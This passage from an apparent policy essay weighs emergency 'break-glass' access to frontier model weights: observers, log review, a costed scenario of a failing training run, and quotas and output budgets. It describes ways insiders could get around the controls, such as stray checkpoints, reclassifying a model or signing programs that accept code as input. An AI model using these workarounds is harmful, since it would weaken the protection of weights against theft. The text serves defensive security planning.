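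The laboratory also has to decide what happens when no approver answers. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest that if Google's approval service is down, an engineer might request to act alone with a written justification, and that this should alert the security team. This makes sense if users are waiting for a service to return. But the laboratory can usually pause a failing training run, so it could keep two approvers on call at all hours and refuse access if it can't reach them.

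### Watching a session

An observer can watch a session live, or a reviewer can read the log later, but only the observer can interrupt a theft. Under the cap of 1 megabyte per second, an observer who cuts the connection after five minutes limits the loss to 300 megabytes, or 0.03% of a one-terabyte model. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning may find that an eight-hour session sent out nearly a hundred times as much.

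An observer watching a researcher's live session has to keep up with the researcher's typing, and one short command may run thousands of lines of code from a package. If she interrupts every command she doesn't follow, the session loses its speed, but letting them all pass leaves the researcher effectively unsupervised.

The reviewer has more time but works from a poor record. A log entry that someone opened an interactive session shows very little about what they did. Barrett and colleagues write that a skilled and motivated insider can easily get around many tools for recording such sessions, and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. Google (2024) similarly calls its monitoring of SSH commands "inherently reactive" and vulnerable to evasion. In the hospitals, by contrast, each override was simple, but there were too many to read.

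Log review can stop a theft partway through, although neither kind of monitoring can undo one, because a laboratory can't alter weights that somebody else already has. A thief who needs 35 sessions has little of value after two or three, so a laboratory could refuse to open a second session on a model until someone has reviewed the first. It could also hold large outputs inside the enclave until a reviewer has examined them, and let the researcher see only a small stream of text during the session. The researcher could still ask follow-up questions, and a review after the session would take place before most of the data left. The laboratory would have to delete the held files promptly.

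Barrett and colleagues want a reviewer who understands the work and is objective, but the people who understand it best are often the researcher's colleagues, who may be less objective. Google usually has teams review their own break-glass use, for example at a weekly meeting, because teammates can recognise an action that the job didn't require. A central team looks for intrusions, since an attacker may move between teams and leave only a few odd events in each. A laboratory needs both kinds of review, particularly when the whole team wants the release to go ahead.

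Google also links access to a reference such as a bug or ticket number, so software can check that the data someone opened belongs to that case. In an enclave, software could compare a session with the fault report that justified it and raise an alert if the researcher opened a different checkpoint from the one in the report.

### A failing run five days before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a one-trillion-parameter model on Saturday. On Monday morning, during the last stage of training, the loss rises sharply. Engineers twice go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the fault returns each time. They pause the run, which leaves 10,000 processors idle. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, this costs $480,000 a day. The proxy model trains normally.

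The company could choose one of three policies:

- **A supervised eager session.** Preparing the room, the custodian and the observer takes three hours, and each diagnostic question then takes half an hour.
- **An expedited signing route.** Reviewers on call test and sign each diagnostic graph in 90 minutes, and each graph may return at most 1 megabyte.
- **No emergency route.** The engineers use the ordinary signing process, which takes six hours per graph, with the same limit on results.

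| | Supervised session | Expedited signing | No emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis that takes 10 questions | 8 hours | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| Cost of idle processors | $160,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| Time left before the release | 112 hours | 105 hours | 60 hours |
| Most data that could leave (1 MB/s cap) | 18 GB | 10 MB | 10 MB |
| Diagnosis that takes 30 questions | 18 hours | 45 hours | 180 hours |
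| Cost of idle processors | $360,000 | $900,000 | $3.6 million |

All three policies leave time for a repair when there are ten questions, but with 30, a company without an emergency route is already two and a half days past its release date when it starts the repair.

The main advantage of a session is that engineers can use it to find faults nobody has imagined. Google has more engineers than most companies and has spent years replacing the command line, but still keeps it for a few teams who debug the most complex problems. An eager session may also be the least bad outcome if senior managers have already decided that the release will go ahead. They could otherwise order the security team to improvise access, which is roughly what the Treasury did, or move the model out of the enclave. A laboratory that has prepared for a session can instead use a locked room, named custodians and a tested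 procedure. Barrett and colleagues recommend practising break-glass access regularly, which a laboratory could do on a harmless proxy model.

However, this policy allows unreviewed code to reach the weights and 1,800 times as much data to leave, and the next team facing a deadline will cite it as a precedent.

Expedited signing would save 45 of the 52 hours that the session saves, and two people could read every program before it ran. Expedited signing isn't an exception if the reviewers apply the usual tests, because the rule sets no minimum review time. Afterwards, the laboratory would have ten signed diagnostic programs it could use on the next failure.

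These savings assume that a review takes 90 minutes. If a proper review takes three hours, the diagnosis takes 30 hours and the route saves only 30 of the 52 hours. Reviewers under pressure might meet the target by skipping tests, which would make the route an unrecorded exception. An attacker could also submit a malicious graph while reviewers are rushed and most likely to miss it. The laboratory would therefore need enough trained reviewers before the crisis, and someone who can suspend the time limit when a program is too complicated to approve quickly.

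There is a good case for having no emergency route. If nobody can open a session, managers cannot pressure anyone to open one, thieves have no emergency credentials to steal, and attackers gain nothing by sabotaging a run to provoke a session. Like AWS, the laboratory would have to find more faults before they reached the protected system, for instance by building better proxies and diagnostic programs. The $1.2 million cost is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Even if it were repaired, a model whose training failed on Monday may not be fit for release on Saturday, because its safety evaluators would have very little time.

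The main argument against a total ban is that people may get around it secretly. Barrett and colleagues warn that if a company doesn't provide adequate tools for testing, its staff will test on live systems and circumvent its controls. Unsigned code won't run in an enclave, but researchers could keep a checkpoint elsewhere "for debugging". Managers could delay classifying a model as needing protection until its training has finished. Or an engineer could submit a diagnostic program that takes a list of operations as input, and reviewers might sign it as a flexible tool. If the list can describe any computation, the engineer has eager access under a valid signature, and nobody will record the sessions as exceptions.

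A laboratory can guard against these workarounds by keeping an inventory of all copies of a model and refusing to sign programs that accept code as input. Evasion by managers is harder to prevent because they decide which models the rule covers. If they are likely to reclassify a model to meet a deadline, allowing recorded emergency access is probably safer than imposing a ban they won't follow.

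On these assumptions, expedited signing is the best first response. The company could still allow an interactive session if the signed programs fail to explain a fault, but teams might then treat signing as a formality before getting a session. To prevent this, the company could require engineers to show the results of the programs they ran and state the question they couldn't write another program to answer.

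### Keeping emergency access rare

If a laboratory allows emergency sessions, it needs rules to keep them from becoming routine, and six measures seem promising. Other organisations already use versions of three, which shows that these are workable but not that they keep emergency access rare. The other three are only proposals for model weights.

| Measure | Status | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
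| Closed list of grounds | In use elsewhere | The power grid's list of exceptional circumstances |
| Approver outside the release schedule | In use elsewhere | The customer's approval in Customer Lockbox |
| Duty to turn each request into a tool | In use elsewhere | Google's audits of emergency grants |
| Yearly quota of sessions | Proposed | None identified |
| Cumulative output budget | Proposed | Google's rate limits on access to user data |
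| Counts reported to the board | Proposed | Google engineers' advice to track misuse of emergency procedures |

A **closed list of grounds** should describe events an auditor can check. "A training fault that returned after two rollbacks and that signed diagnostics failed to explain" would be suitable, but "urgent research need" would cover nearly everything. The list should explicitly exclude release dates. Someone has to compare the stated ground with the evidence, because teams will learn to describe their problems in the list's terms, as hospital staff learned which reasons to pick from a menu.

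The **approver outside the release schedule** would be a person whose pay, promotion and reporting line don't depend on the delayed project. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox comes close because the customer who approves access doesn't work for Microsoft, but a customer with a broken mailbox still has a reason to approve. An outsider may not understand the request well enough to challenge it, so the laboratory could pair the outsider with a technical approver and let either of them refuse.

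A **yearly quota** of, for example, three sessions makes managers weigh each emergency against others that might need a session. However, a team may use a leftover session in December just because it is available, and a real emergency may come after the quota has run out. Unused sessions should lapse without affecting the next year's quota. Teams should be able to exceed the quota only with the chief executive's approval and immediate notice to the board, so that the limit doesn't rise unnoticed.

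A **cumulative output budget** caps the total amount of data that can leave across all sessions. Suppose the laboratory sets the cap at 10% of a model. Three full eight-hour sessions would fit within that budget at 1 megabyte per second, or 34 at a tenth of that speed. A slower link therefore allows many more sessions at the same risk. Hardware at the enclave's boundary should do the counting, and the budget should last for as long as the weights need protection. A budget wouldn't stop sabotage. If researchers have used it up on legitimate results when a serious fault occurs, the laboratory will also be tempted to raise it.

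**Counts reported to the board** should include requests, refusals, renewals, total hours and data released, along with the age of the oldest open exception. It would also be useful to report how often engineers use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, which Czapiński and Wolafka recommend tracking. Teams may respond by relabelling sessions as maintenance or by asking a custodian to type for them, so the count has to include every time someone ran unsigned commands on the weights. Board members would at least have to see a rising count and leave a record of what they did about it, even if they want the release as much as the managers do.

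The **duty to turn each request into a supported tool** is meant to reduce the demand for sessions. Within 30 days of a session, its team and the reviewers would either build a signed program for answering the same questions or explain in writing why they can't. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated break-glass use for a task as a sign that engineers need a safer way to do it, and Google says its safe proxies largely eliminate the need for temporary grants. The laboratory has to assign people to build these tools, because a team that has just met its deadline will already be working toward the next. It should also remove tools that nobody uses, since every signed program adds to the trusted code base.
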